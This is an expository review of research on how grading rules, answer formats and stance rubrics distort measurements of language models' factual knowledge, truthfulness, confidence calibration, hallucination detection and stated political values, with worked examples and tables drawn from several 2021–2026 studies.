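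A model could give the same answer however a question is worded and still fail almost every other question about the subject. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore also tested related facts. They began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

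To find out which answers would hold up, they built a set of 2,000 facts that do not change over time, with 500 each from science, arts and culture, social sciences, and sports. Each fact has an average of 7.84 related questions. For the fact that the mathematician Marcelo Viana held a certain office, the related questions might ask about his profession, something that follows from holding the office, or which of several people fits a description.

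A language model wrote the related questions. Another model instance had to answer each one without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a model with web search checked the facts. Three human experts reviewed the remaining questions and kept only those that at least two of them approved.

The neighbourhood score multiplies the model's accuracy on the main question by the geometric mean of its accuracy on the $m$ related ones:

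$$S = \hat p_0 \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i^{\,1/m}$$

Here $\hat p_0$ is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and $\hat p_i$ is the share for related question $i$. If a model always answers the main question and seven of eight related ones correctly, but answers the eighth correctly only 10% of the time, its score is $0.1^{1/8} = 0.75$. If it never gets the eighth right, the score is zero. One faulty related question could therefore reduce a fact's score to zero, which makes the human review especially important.

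Xu and colleagues then took only the facts that a model always answered correctly, and compared the 35% that had the highest neighbourhood scores to the 35% that had the lowest. The table shows how far accuracy fell after a single piece of interference from either other speakers or a cited source.

| Model | Other speakers, high scores | Other speakers, low scores | Cited source, high scores | Cited source, low scores |
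|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

The gap is between 7 and 12 points in every comparison, so the neighbourhood score predicts something that 30 identical answers do not. It is less clear whether the score would outperform a good paraphrase test, because all 30 samples used the original wording and a simple rewording might also have changed some of the fragile answers.

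The score seems to measure how much a model knows about a subject, and more knowledge plausibly makes an answer harder to dislodge. A model can score low without contradicting itself, just as someone can know that Viana held an office without knowing anything else about him. The score also counts correct answers, so a model with a coherent but false picture of Viana would score badly.

Interference also does more than reword the question. If several speakers agree on another answer, or a respected source gives one, a model has some reason to reconsider, so part of the fall to 33.8% may reflect trust in other people's testimony. Xu and colleagues' other kind of interference gives a model much less reason to switch, because it consists of true statements about the wrong person that don't present that person as the answer. Switching after reading them is therefore stronger evidence of inconsistency.

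## How matching rules change truthfulness scores

Researchers usually measure a model's truthfulness by comparing its answers with reference answers, which again requires a rule for what counts as the same answer. If the rule is too strict, true statements count as false, and anything researchers build on those labels contains the same error.

### Three scores from one benchmark

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. Researchers use them to compute three kinds of score:

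- For the generation score, the model writes an answer and a person judges whether it is true. An answer passes if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes.
- For the single-true score, the researcher takes one true reference answer and the false ones, and computes how probable the model finds each. The model gets the point if the true answer is the most probable.
- For the multiple-true score, the researcher adds up the probabilities of all the true reference answers and divides by the total for true and false ones together.

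Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 to three true answers about the mirror, 0.05 to the false answer "seven years of bad luck", and 0.01 to another false answer. (Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) The single-true score is 0, because 0.05 is higher than 0.04. The multiple-true score is the true answers' share of the total probability, which is 0.09 out of 0.15, or 60%. If asked to write its own answer, the model might produce a sentence on neither list, such as "You will need a new mirror", and pass.

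The multiple-true score treats all the listed true answers as the same answer, so adding another paraphrase to the true list raises the score even if the model hasn't changed. Length also matters. Each extra word multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so a long true answer can get a lower probability than a short false one just because it is longer.

On the generation task, the best GPT-3 setting and a tiny model with 60 million parameters both gave truthful answers to 58% of questions. But 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 8% of the tiny model's. A human participant's answers were true 94% of the time, and both true and informative 87% of the time.

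Lin and colleagues also tried replacing the human judges with word overlap, marking an answer true if it was closer to a true reference than to a false one. This agreed with people on 89% of GPT-3's answers to the default prompt, but marking every answer false would have agreed on 80%. On the human participant's answers, agreement was 72%. Only 6% of those answers were false, so most of the disagreements must be true answers marked false, and word overlap would have given the participant a score somewhere between 66% and 78% instead of 94%. A version of GPT-3 trained to judge the answers did better, at 90%, but it tended to mark long or qualified answers false. For example, it rejected a correct explanation of why astronauts feel weightless on a space station even though gravity still acts there.

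In these 2021 results, the largest models were generally the least truthful, but by 2025 the most capable models often scored highest, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025). The scoring problems lasted longer. When a prompt shows all the options together, a model can look for the odd one out, because several of the false options may be paraphrases of each other. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

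The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Nearly all models scored higher on it, though guessing alone now gives 50%. The pairs still contain clues to which answer is true. *Judging by the Cover* describes a basic statistical classifier that, again without the question, helps tell the true answers from the false ones by six surface features, such as word count and whether the answer opens with a negation.

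This makes a recent pair of scores hard to interpret. *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 80.7% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 49.6% when it wrote its own answers. We should expect some gap, because recognising a true answer is easier than producing one. But the paper measures correctness by combining an LLM judge with word overlap, so a well-informed answer could lose marks for unusual wording. A decision tree can also score almost 80.7% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

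### What a model finds probable and what it writes

The single-true and multiple-true scores rely on the assumption that a model will generate whichever listed option it gives a higher probability. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested this assumption on models they had trained on false capitals, so they knew which falsehood to look for. In one experiment, they trained three models on 128 false statements about each of 12 countries. They then asked for the capital and compared each written reply with the probabilities the model gave to the true and false cities.

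Llama-3.1 8B asserted a false capital 17 times, and in 10 of those cases the true capital had the higher score. The same thing happened five times with Gemma-2 9B and once with Qwen2.5 1.5B. No model wrote the true capital when the false one scored higher. In this experiment, a truthfulness score based on probabilities would therefore have missed some false assertions but would not have counted any true answer as false. Each model was trained only once, and in an unusual way, so the rate may be quite different in ordinary models.

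As with option letters, the scores can mislead when a model usually begins its reply with something other than the answers being scored. Suppose it starts with "Paris" 2% of the time and "Berlin" 1% of the time, but nearly always starts with "The capital of France is" and then continues with "Berlin". Paris gets the higher score, but a user will almost always read Berlin.

The rule for matching written answers mattered just as much. If Tian and Rizoiu accepted only replies that consisted of the city's name, Llama gave the false capital for 1 of 12 countries and Gemma for 11. If they also accepted complete statements about the right country, the same replies gave 6 and 12. When they asked for a sentence instead of a city, both models asserted 11 false capitals. Someone who had seen only the first pair of numbers would have concluded that Llama resists misinformation far better than Gemma.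 (The researchers added the looser rule after reading the outputs, but they applied it to every model, and it found no false capitals in the models trained on true statements.)

They also tested whether the false fact affected decisions. In each game, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed program then picked whichever of eight cities best fitted the answers. After 1,000 false statements per country, Llama-3.1 8B preferred the false capital in 99.4% of direct comparisons, but the program picked the true capital in 88.4% of games and the false one in 2.8%. By the definition of belief used here, this model doesn't have a firm belief in either capital.

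### One fact in short and long answers

A model may also give a different answer when a question is part of a larger request. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) wrote five factual questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered each topic's five questions one at a time, and separately answered a single long query asking for all five facts. An LLM judge marked each fact right or wrong. It agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones.

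For nearly every model, the short and long answers received the same mark on 73% to 78% of the facts. ul Islam and colleagues take this uniformity as a sign that the level of consistency is built into current models. The correctness label could explain part of it. Most models were right about 30% to 50% of the time, and at those rates the marks would match on 50% to 58% of facts by chance alone.

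Most of the matches also came from facts that a model got wrong both times. In the paper, the share of facts a model got right both times minus the share it got wrong both times ranged from −0.01 to −0.51. A model with 75% matching marks and a difference of −0.51 would have been right both times on 12% of facts and wrong both times on 63%.

Some of these matches pair two different wrong answers. In the paper's example, the correct dates are 264 to 241 BCE, and a model that answers "264 to 243 BCE" and then "264 to 241 AD" counts as consistent. Ul Islam and colleagues chose this rule to separate facts a model doesn't know from facts it knows but sometimes fails to produce. The "consistent" label suits that purpose, but it can't identify a stable false belief.

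The changes from right to wrong are more informative. Most models were less accurate in long answers, and accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact in the query to 30% for the fifth. Later facts may be more obscure, which could explain some of that decline. Even so, a short-answer benchmark will tend to overstate how reliable these models are in long answers.

### How exact match chose the wrong confidence rule

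Wrong labels can also lead researchers to bad decisions. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied how developers choose a confidence rule, which assigns each answer a probability of being correct. The simplest rule uses the probability written in the model's response. Other rules adjust that probability using a curve fitted to earlier answers, or give every answer the same probability. A system can then withhold any answer whose confidence is too low.

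Developers often choose the rule with the lowest Brier score, which is the average of $(p - \ell)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence and $\ell$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The choice therefore depends on who or what decides which answers are correct.

In a pilot study, two models answered questions from three well-known data sets. Feng and colleagues used exact match against the reference answers to fit the curves and choose the rules. People then labeled a separate set of answers, judging 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 and all of the 26. The models' measured accuracy was 48% under exact match and 82% under human judgment.

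The chosen rules scored 0.239 better than the models' stated confidence with exact-match labels, but 0.103 worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) with human labels. The answers and confidence values were the same in both comparisons.

The main drawback of the chosen rules is that they would withhold many correct answers. If the system showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, it would show 57 fewer correct answers per 100 using these rules than using the stated confidence, and only 8 fewer wrong ones.

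### The identity behind the reversal

Take one answer, and let rule $a$ give it confidence $p_a$ and rule $b$ give it $p_b$. If the grader's score is $s$, the difference between the two squared errors is

$$(p_a - s)^2 - (p_b - s)^2 = p_a^2 - p_b^2 - 2s(p_a - p_b)$$

With the human label $Y$ in place of $s$, the first two terms on the right are the same. Subtracting the human version from the grader's version cancels them and leaves $-2(p_a - p_b)(s - Y)$. Averaged over $n$ answers, with $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_Y$ for the difference between the rules' Brier scores under each set of labels, this gives

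$$\Delta_s - \Delta_Y = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{ai} - p_{bi})(s_i - Y_i)$$

A negative difference favours rule $a$. An error by the grader matters only if the two rules disagree about that answer, and in proportion to how much they disagree.

In one of the paper's cases, exact match rejected a correct answer from the model. The adjusted rule gave a confidence of 0.72, and the model's stated confidence was 1.00. Under the human label, the squared errors are $0.28^2 = 0.078$ and 0, so the stated confidence is better by 0.078. Under exact match, they are $0.72^2 = 0.518$ and 1, so the adjusted rule is better by 0.482. Switching from the human label to exact match therefore changes the difference in squared error (adjusted minus stated) by −0.56, which matches the identity's $-2 \times (-0.28) \times (-1)$.

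All 48 errors in the pilot were correct answers that exact match rejected, so each error favoured whichever rule assigned lower confidence to the correct answer. The total shift was −0.239 − 0.103 = −0.342. By the identity, the chosen rules must have assigned these answers confidence 0.50 lower, on average, than the models did.

This result is less surprising than it seems, because Feng and colleagues used exact match both to fit the curves and to choose among them. A rule fitted to predict which answers will match the reference text should do well when matching that text is the goal. But developers do the same whenever they tune a system on a benchmark's own labels.

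The size of the effect is uncertain. In the pilot, the researchers chose a separate rule for each combination of model and data set, using about 16 questions each time, so some of the choices may have been poor by chance. They then repeated the study on 255 new questions and chose one rule for all models and data sets. The chosen rule again scored higher under exact match, by 0.121. Under human labels, it was worse by only 0.017 (interval −0.031 to 0.060). The loss was clearer, at 0.051, if replies that declined to answer counted as failures. The new data therefore confirm that exact match overstates how well such rules perform, but they are weak evidence that it leads developers to choose a worse rule.

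### Strict and lenient graders

Feng and colleagues next compared graders on 998 answers that five older systems gave to trivia and search questions. People checked 400 of the answers by looking up the facts. A grader's strict error is the average score it takes away from correct answers, and its lenient error is the average score it gives to wrong ones. The last two columns of the table apply these errors to hypothetical models that are right 70% and 30% of the time.

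| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Measured accuracy, true value 70% | Measured accuracy, true value 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 13% | 6% |
| Word overlap (token F1) | 0.666 | 0.069 | 25% | 15% |
| Reference appears in the answer | 0.284 | 0.058 | 52% | 26% |
| BEM, a model trained to spot equivalent answers | 0.153 | 0.395 | 71% | 53% |
| LLM judge, right or wrong | 0.198 | 0.027 | 57% | 26% |
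| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 61% | 30% |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 66% | 33% |

Exact match did much worse here than in the pilot, where it rejected 42% of correct answers. This is probably because the pilot asked for concise answers, while many of these systems replied in full sentences. BEM's estimate of the first model's accuracy is almost exactly right, but only because its two kinds of error cancel out at 70% accuracy. Its estimate for the second model is off by 23 points.

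The LLM judges in the table could compare answers only with the reference answers, so even a perfect judge of sameness would reject a correct answer when the reference was wrong. For example, one question asks for the largest city in Ohio, and its reference answer is Cleveland. Such a judge would reject "Columbus", which is correct today. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers rejected for not matching the references were factually correct, while 4% of accepted answers were factually wrong.

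Their own grader, FactForm, addresses this problem by adding evidence. It accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise it uses a short note that a language model compiles from Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer can't influence the evidence. The judge fills in a fixed form, and a program converts it into a score.

Much of the improvement came from the note. The average of the two errors was 0.112 for the right-or-wrong judge, 0.095 for the same judge with the note, and 0.077 for FactForm. The note can also cause errors. One was worded so loosely that FactForm accepted force 9 for a gale, which is force 8 on the Beaufort wind scale.

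FactForm's lead also depends on the model that does the judging. The figures above all come from using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. With GPT-6.1 Terra, on the answers that every grader scored, FactForm's average error was 0.071 and the ordinary judges' was about 0.05, a difference that could be due to chance. The two human annotators also agreed less on the answers where FactForm and the ordinary judges had disagreed, with a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.85 on a random sample of the rest.

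### Detectors of made-up answers

How well a detector of hallucinations (made-up answers) appears to work also depends on how answers are labelled right or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two labelling methods. The older method uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and counts an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.3. The newer method uses GPT-4o-mini, an LLM, to judge whether the answer is correct.

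The table shows the AUROC of six detectors for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words it generated. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet use the model's internal activity.

| Detector | Word overlap as the label | LLM judge as the label |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
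| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the loss by the lower score. It is more useful to compare the scores with chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. By that measure, perplexity lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing, and semantic entropy lost about a third. Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first, so a developer choosing the top-ranked detector would have picked a different one.

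Answer length explains much of this. If the reference is the single word "Canberra" and an answer of $n$ words contains it once, the ROUGE-L score is $2/(n+1)$. "The capital is Canberra" therefore scores 0.40 and counts as correct, while "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. Under this rule, a detector that only reacts to long answers will seem to detect falsehoods. For Mistral, the correlation between Eigenscore and answer length was 0.89. When the researchers repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers four times, adding no new claims, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 under the overlap labels.

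Wrong answers tended to be longer even when the LLM judge marked them, so the link between length and error isn't only an artefact. When Mistral's prompt included five example answers, the average length of its sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.713, nearly as good as semantic entropy at 0.732.

The large drops also did not occur in every case. For Llama-3.1 8B, perplexity's average score over three data sets rose from 0.715 with overlap labels to 0.725 with the judge's labels, and semantic entropy's score rose slightly too. Including sample answers in the prompt usually narrowed the gap between scores under the two kinds of labels, presumably because the models then wrote answers similar in form to the references. However, it had little effect on the gap for perplexity with Mistral.

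The LLM judge wrongly flags fewer correct answers than word overlap does, but it still flags many. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. Each method caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But 60% of the answers that word overlap flagged were correct, compared with 26% of those that the judge flagged. Both percentages of wrongly flagged answers would be lower in an ordinary sample with fewer disputed answers.

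### When the grader matters little

Capable graders can agree almost completely. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grade the same 4,160 responses from 13 models, and the two gave the same label to 98.2% of them. Most disagreements involved the labels "partially correct" or "other", which the study leaves out of its accuracy figures, so switching graders would hardly have changed its results.

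The way the questions were chosen and asked contributed a lot to this agreement. Calderon and colleagues kept only facts that don't change over time, discarded any question for which a search turned up several possible answers, and told the models to reply with the answer alone. This filtering should remove most outdated reference answers, like Cleveland. Without it, high agreement would be weaker evidence that the grades are correct, because two graders using the same outdated reference will make the same mistake.

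Even a poor grader can rank models correctly if it treats them alike. Suppose it rejects a share $m$ of correct answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A model with true accuracy $A$ then has a measured accuracy of $A(1-m) + (1-A)f$, and the measured gap between two models is

$$(A_1 - A_2)(1 - m - f)$$

The models stay in the same order as long as $m + f$ is below 1, but the gap between their scores shrinks. With the error rates in the table of graders, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.8 points under the right-or-wrong LLM judge and 1.7 under exact match. The order is no longer guaranteed when one model answers in a word and another in a sentence, because exact match then rejects far more of the second model's correct answers.

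Weak models are harder to grade consistently. Calderon and colleagues tried three ways of handling partially correct and unclassifiable replies. The share of facts counted as stored in GPT-5 stayed between 95.3% and 95.9%. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, it ranged from 14.3% to 21.6%, and the strictest way excluded 46% of the facts.

Even with a reliable grader, results can also vary widely with how a study defines knowledge. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model usually gets at least one of two prompts right, both of which include the text that precedes the fact in Wikipedia. They count it as known if the model usually gets all four questions about it right, including two that ask about the fact in reverse. For GPT-5 without extended reasoning, 95% of the facts counted as stored but only 62% as known. Part of that gap comes from the helpful context in the first test,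 and part from requiring a correct answer to every question instead of at least one.

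## How answer formats and stance rubrics change stated values

Researchers measure a model's stated values in two steps. First they choose an answer format, such as one of four options, a single letter, or an essay, which limits what the model can say. Then a person or an LLM judge uses a rubric, a set of rules, to assign the reply a stance. Moore and colleagues changed the format and found that models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers. Changing the rubric can also change the recorded value, even if the model's words stay the same.

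### Forced choices on the Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". For each one, respondents pick one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

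In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. Only three checked whether the results held when they changed the prompt rather than just repeating it.

They then gave the test to ten models of the time without telling them to choose an option. Three of the four OpenAI models never picked one, and the fourth did so for one of the 62 statements. The model that picked an option most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so only 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, but only 6 refused to answer, while 63 argued both sides and 22 argued for one side. The format therefore discarded some replies that favored a side.

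Instructions to force a choice worked on some models but not others. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the strongest warned that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models picked an option at least 81% of the time under every version, while the GPT-4 models hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt added threats. A forced-choice score therefore describes how a model answers under one kind of instruction, and some models have no score to report.

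The wording of the question also changed the models' answers. Röttger and colleagues put ten versions of the opening question to Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, changing "your opinion" to "your view", for example. Across these versions, Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing with 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 with 23. The changes moved each model further across the compass than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions, but both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter under all ten wordings.

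In the last experiment, the models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each statement, and GPT-4 labelled each text's stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in open text. Mistral did the same for 23. No statement changed in the opposite direction.

Röttger and colleagues report that most of the changes on economic statements moved the models to the right. Since every change was from agreement to disagreement, its political direction depends on how the test words its statements. A bias towards agreeing when options are listed, or towards disagreeing in essays, could have produced the same shift without any change in political views. The open-text prompts removed the options but still told the model to take a clear stance.

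### Letters, whole options and written answers

Researchers can also read a model's answer to one multiple-choice question in several ways. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three of them on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, using open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters:

- the probability of each option's letter as the next word
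- the perplexity of each whole option, such as "A. Strongly agree"
- the option chosen in ten randomly sampled written answers

All three methods gave noticeably different values when the prompt style, the order of the options or the labels changed, though larger models were steadier. Written answers were not reliably steadier than letter probabilities across prompt styles, unlike in some earlier work on exam questions. Reading the wrong token could matter more than the choice of method. Some models treat "A" with a space before it as a different token from "A" without one, and confusing the two could change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

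Scoring whole options was the steadiest method on average, but part of that steadiness comes from how the scores are calculated. Perplexity averages over the words of an option, which brings the options' scores closer together. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 80% and B 20%, and each letter is followed by two words that the model is certain of. The whole-option scores are then proportional to $0.8^{1/3}$ and $0.2^{1/3}$, which gives 61% and 39%. If a new prompt swaps the probabilities of A and B, A's share falls by 60 points under the letter method and by 23 under the whole-option method. The whole-option method will therefore look steadier on any measure that compares probabilities, even though the preferred option changes under both methods.

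A method can give steady results without being informative, so Shen and colleagues also tested whether the measured values predicted how models rated actions in everyday scenarios. In one scenario, a spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home, and a model that rates family as very important should favour agreeing. The correlation was usually weak, between 0.1 and 0.3. The scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and checked, may partly explain this, since a person devoted to family could also prefer a good care home nearby.

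Measured values also vary with answer length. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* inferred values from short answers by recording which action a model chose in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. For long answers, it asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important first, and treated values that appeared early as the preferred ones. The values from short and long answers correlated weakly. Among the long answers, the rankings from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched the rankings from 5.

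But the study changed the measuring method along with the length. A model might choose to tell a friend the truth and still open its essay with an argument about loyalty. Random variation also limits how strongly the two measurements can correlate. If each correlated at only 0.5 with a repeat of itself, the two would correlate at about 0.5 even if the underlying values were identical. This probably matters for OLMo 7B, whose repeated long answers agreed poorly with one another. The weak correlations are good evidence that researchers can't substitute one measurement for the other, but weaker evidence that the models' values change with length.

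### Pressure and framing in open text

The format still influences a model's answers when the model writes freely. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held 7,500 scripted conversations with six current systems. In each conversation, a user described some views, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

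Pressing models for an answer had much the same effect as the older forced-choice prompts. Asked whether Catalonia should be independent, DeepSeek V4 Flash took a position in 19% of its first replies, 95% after one press and 97% after two. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 9%, 32% and 50%. An audit that stopped at the first question would have found that both systems mostly declined to take sides. GPT-5.5 needed little pressing, and on abortion it refused only 7% of the time, compared with 76% to 100% for the other five systems.

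Timoneda also cites a 2026 study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on political questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Referendums are about specific proposals, while questionnaire items are often about broad principles, so both results can be accurate for the same model.

The type of task also affects the stance a model expresses. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) asked GPT 5.4 mini for help with writing, for information and for opinions on six contested topics, and measured the average lean of its replies from −2 (entirely on one side) to +2 (entirely on the other). When users expressed scepticism about adopting AI, the replies leaned towards scepticism by 1.74 in writing tasks, 0.68 in requests for opinions and 0.56 in requests for information. The writing figure mostly measures compliance, since a user who asks for a critical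 essay wants the model to write one.

Even prompts meant to be neutral can push a model's answers to one side. Chalkidis compared prompts made by inserting a topic phrase into a template with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from real examples. On neutral requests for information about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini leaned towards urgency by 1.63 with the template prompts and by 0.39 with Claude's prompts. Across all 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 with the template prompts and 0.07 with Claude's.

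Chalkidis attributes the gap to topic phrases such as "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presuppose that a response is needed. Three human raters found the written prompts about as realistic as real ones and the templates less realistic. Some of the gap could still come from written prompts that ask narrower questions and leave less room to take a side. Either way, a researcher would have reported a strong stance on climate policy using only the templates and a mild one using only the written prompts.

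### Where neutral ends

The second step is to assign a stance to the text. Röttger and colleagues' later framework, IssueBench, uses a five-point scale, which Chalkidis adopted with one change. A reply scores 1 if it sides exclusively with one pole, 5 if it sides exclusively with the other, and 3 if it is neutral or ambivalent. In IssueBench, a reply had to side with a pole "overwhelmingly (90%)" to score 2 or 4. Chalkidis lowered this to "substantially (75%)" so that judges would not record a clear but qualified stance as neutral.

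The lean of a set of $N$ replies is their average score minus the midpoint:

$$\text{lean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k - 3$$

Suppose a model gives ten replies about immigration, and higher scores mean more support for fewer restrictions. Three replies are evenly balanced, and seven put about 80% of their weight behind fewer restrictions while conceding some points to the other side. Under the 90% threshold, all ten score 3 and the lean is 0, so the model looks neutral. Under the 75% threshold, the seven score 4, which raises the average to 3.7 and the lean to 0.7, so the same replies look partisan.

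The change also affects how consistent the model seems. The table shows this set of replies and two others, with pairwise agreement counting equal scores as the same answer.

| Ten replies | Lean, 90% threshold | Lean, 75% threshold | Agreement, 90% threshold | Agreement, 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three balanced, seven 80% for fewer restrictions | 0 | 0.7 | 100% | 53% |
| Five 80% for fewer restrictions, five 80% for more | 0 | 0 | 100% | 44% |
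| Five 80% and five 95% for fewer restrictions | 0.5 | 1.0 | 44% | 100% |

Agreement falls in two rows and rises in the last. Both scales have five categories and differ only in their boundaries, so neither threshold gives a coarser test. The lower threshold separates mild leaning from balance but groups mild leaning with strong leaning.

In the second row, opposite leanings cancel, so the lean is 0 under both thresholds. The stricter threshold also makes this model look perfectly consistent.

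The lower threshold seems better for studying influence on users, since a reader would probably notice if a text gave one side 80% of the weight. The percentages are imprecise, because neither rubric specifies whether 75% refers to sentences, arguments or overall impression, and an LLM judge does not count any of these. How much the choice of threshold matters on real data depends on how many replies fall between the two.

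### Agreement between stance judges

Chalkidis used three judges from different developers and took the majority verdict. The judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 for replies to templates and 0.82 for replies to written prompts. This shows that they applied the rubric in similar ways, but not that 75% is the right threshold, because they could agree just as closely with a threshold of 90%.

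In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 labeled 27,828 answers as taking a position, refusing, or asserting a default (stating one side as plain fact). The two models chose the same label for 93.9% of answers, with a kappa of 0.885. When both scored an answer's stance from 0 to 10, their scores correlated at 0.923.

These figures vary widely between topics. For questions about gun control, the correlation between the judges' stance scores was only 0.40. Much of the disagreement came from one-word answers. The judges saw each answer without the conversation around it, so they couldn't tell what stance a bare "Yes" expressed.

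Timoneda compared systems' answers to a user sympathetic to the Nazi period with their answers to a neutral user. For Grok, the difference between the two changed sign depending on the judge, because Grok often replied with a single "Yes" when pressed on whether Nazism was evil. In context, that reply was the strongest possible condemnation, but in many cases one judge scored it 5 and the other 0. After Timoneda rescored these replies in context, every Grok answer to either user received a 10 and the difference disappeared. Timoneda draws no conclusion from the original difference.

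It does rely on a gun-control result with the same weakness. Grok's answers about guns appeared to follow the user's views on abortion, moving 0.27 points on the ten-point scale for each step from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The shift was 0.43 points when GPT-5.5 was the only judge, but 0.11 when Claude Opus 4.8 was, and the smaller shift could be due to chance. Claude gave both "Yes" and "No" to free access to guns a 5, which erased the difference it was supposed to measure.

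Grok's exact words are better evidence than either judge's assessment. Among answers that took a position, Grok gave a bare "Yes" in 35% of those to strongly conservative users and none of those to liberal users. So the effect is probably real, at least for strongly conservative users.

Two judges can also agree more with each other than with people. Timoneda hand-scored 700 answers about abortion from an earlier GPT model, and the judges' average scores correlated with the hand scores at 0.74. The correlation covers only 145 answers, because the judges had labelled most of the rest as refusals. The earlier model never argued for restricting abortion, and such a narrow range of answers tends to lower a correlation.

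Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a correlation of 0.626 between the average of three LLM judges and the average of three human raters, so the judges' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. But Fu and colleagues chose all 100 responses from the condition in which the judges agreed least, where the prompt gave both the user's political identity and an opinion. The judges are likely to agree better with people on easier material.

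Fu and colleagues mainly report how far a model's stance shifts when the prompt reveals something about the user. They assume that any bias in the judges stays about the same across conditions, so subtracting the scores removes it. The judges ranked the models' baseline leanings almost identically (rank correlations of at least 0.91), but they agreed less on the shifts in the hard condition (0.38 to 0.76). Averages over hundreds of responses can still be informative, but a single response's score does not reliably predict what a person would think of it.

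### What happens to refusals

Many replies to political questions set out both sides and endorse neither. The studies handle such a reply in quite different ways.

| Study and format | How it counts a reply that takes neither side |
|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues, multiple choice | Invalid |
| Röttger and colleagues, open text | "Neither" |
| Shen and colleagues, written answers | An equal fraction of a vote for every option |
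| Chalkidis, open text | Neutral, with a lean of 0 |
| Timoneda, open text | A refusal, left out of the main stance scores |

Leaving out refusals can make a model look much more consistent. Suppose a model supports a policy under four wordings and declines to take a side under six. Without the refusals, the four remaining answers form six pairs, all of which match, so agreement is 100%. If refusing counts as a separate answer, 21 of 45 pairs match, or 47%. The 100% figure doesn't reflect that a user who asks twice in different words may well get support once and a refusal the other time.

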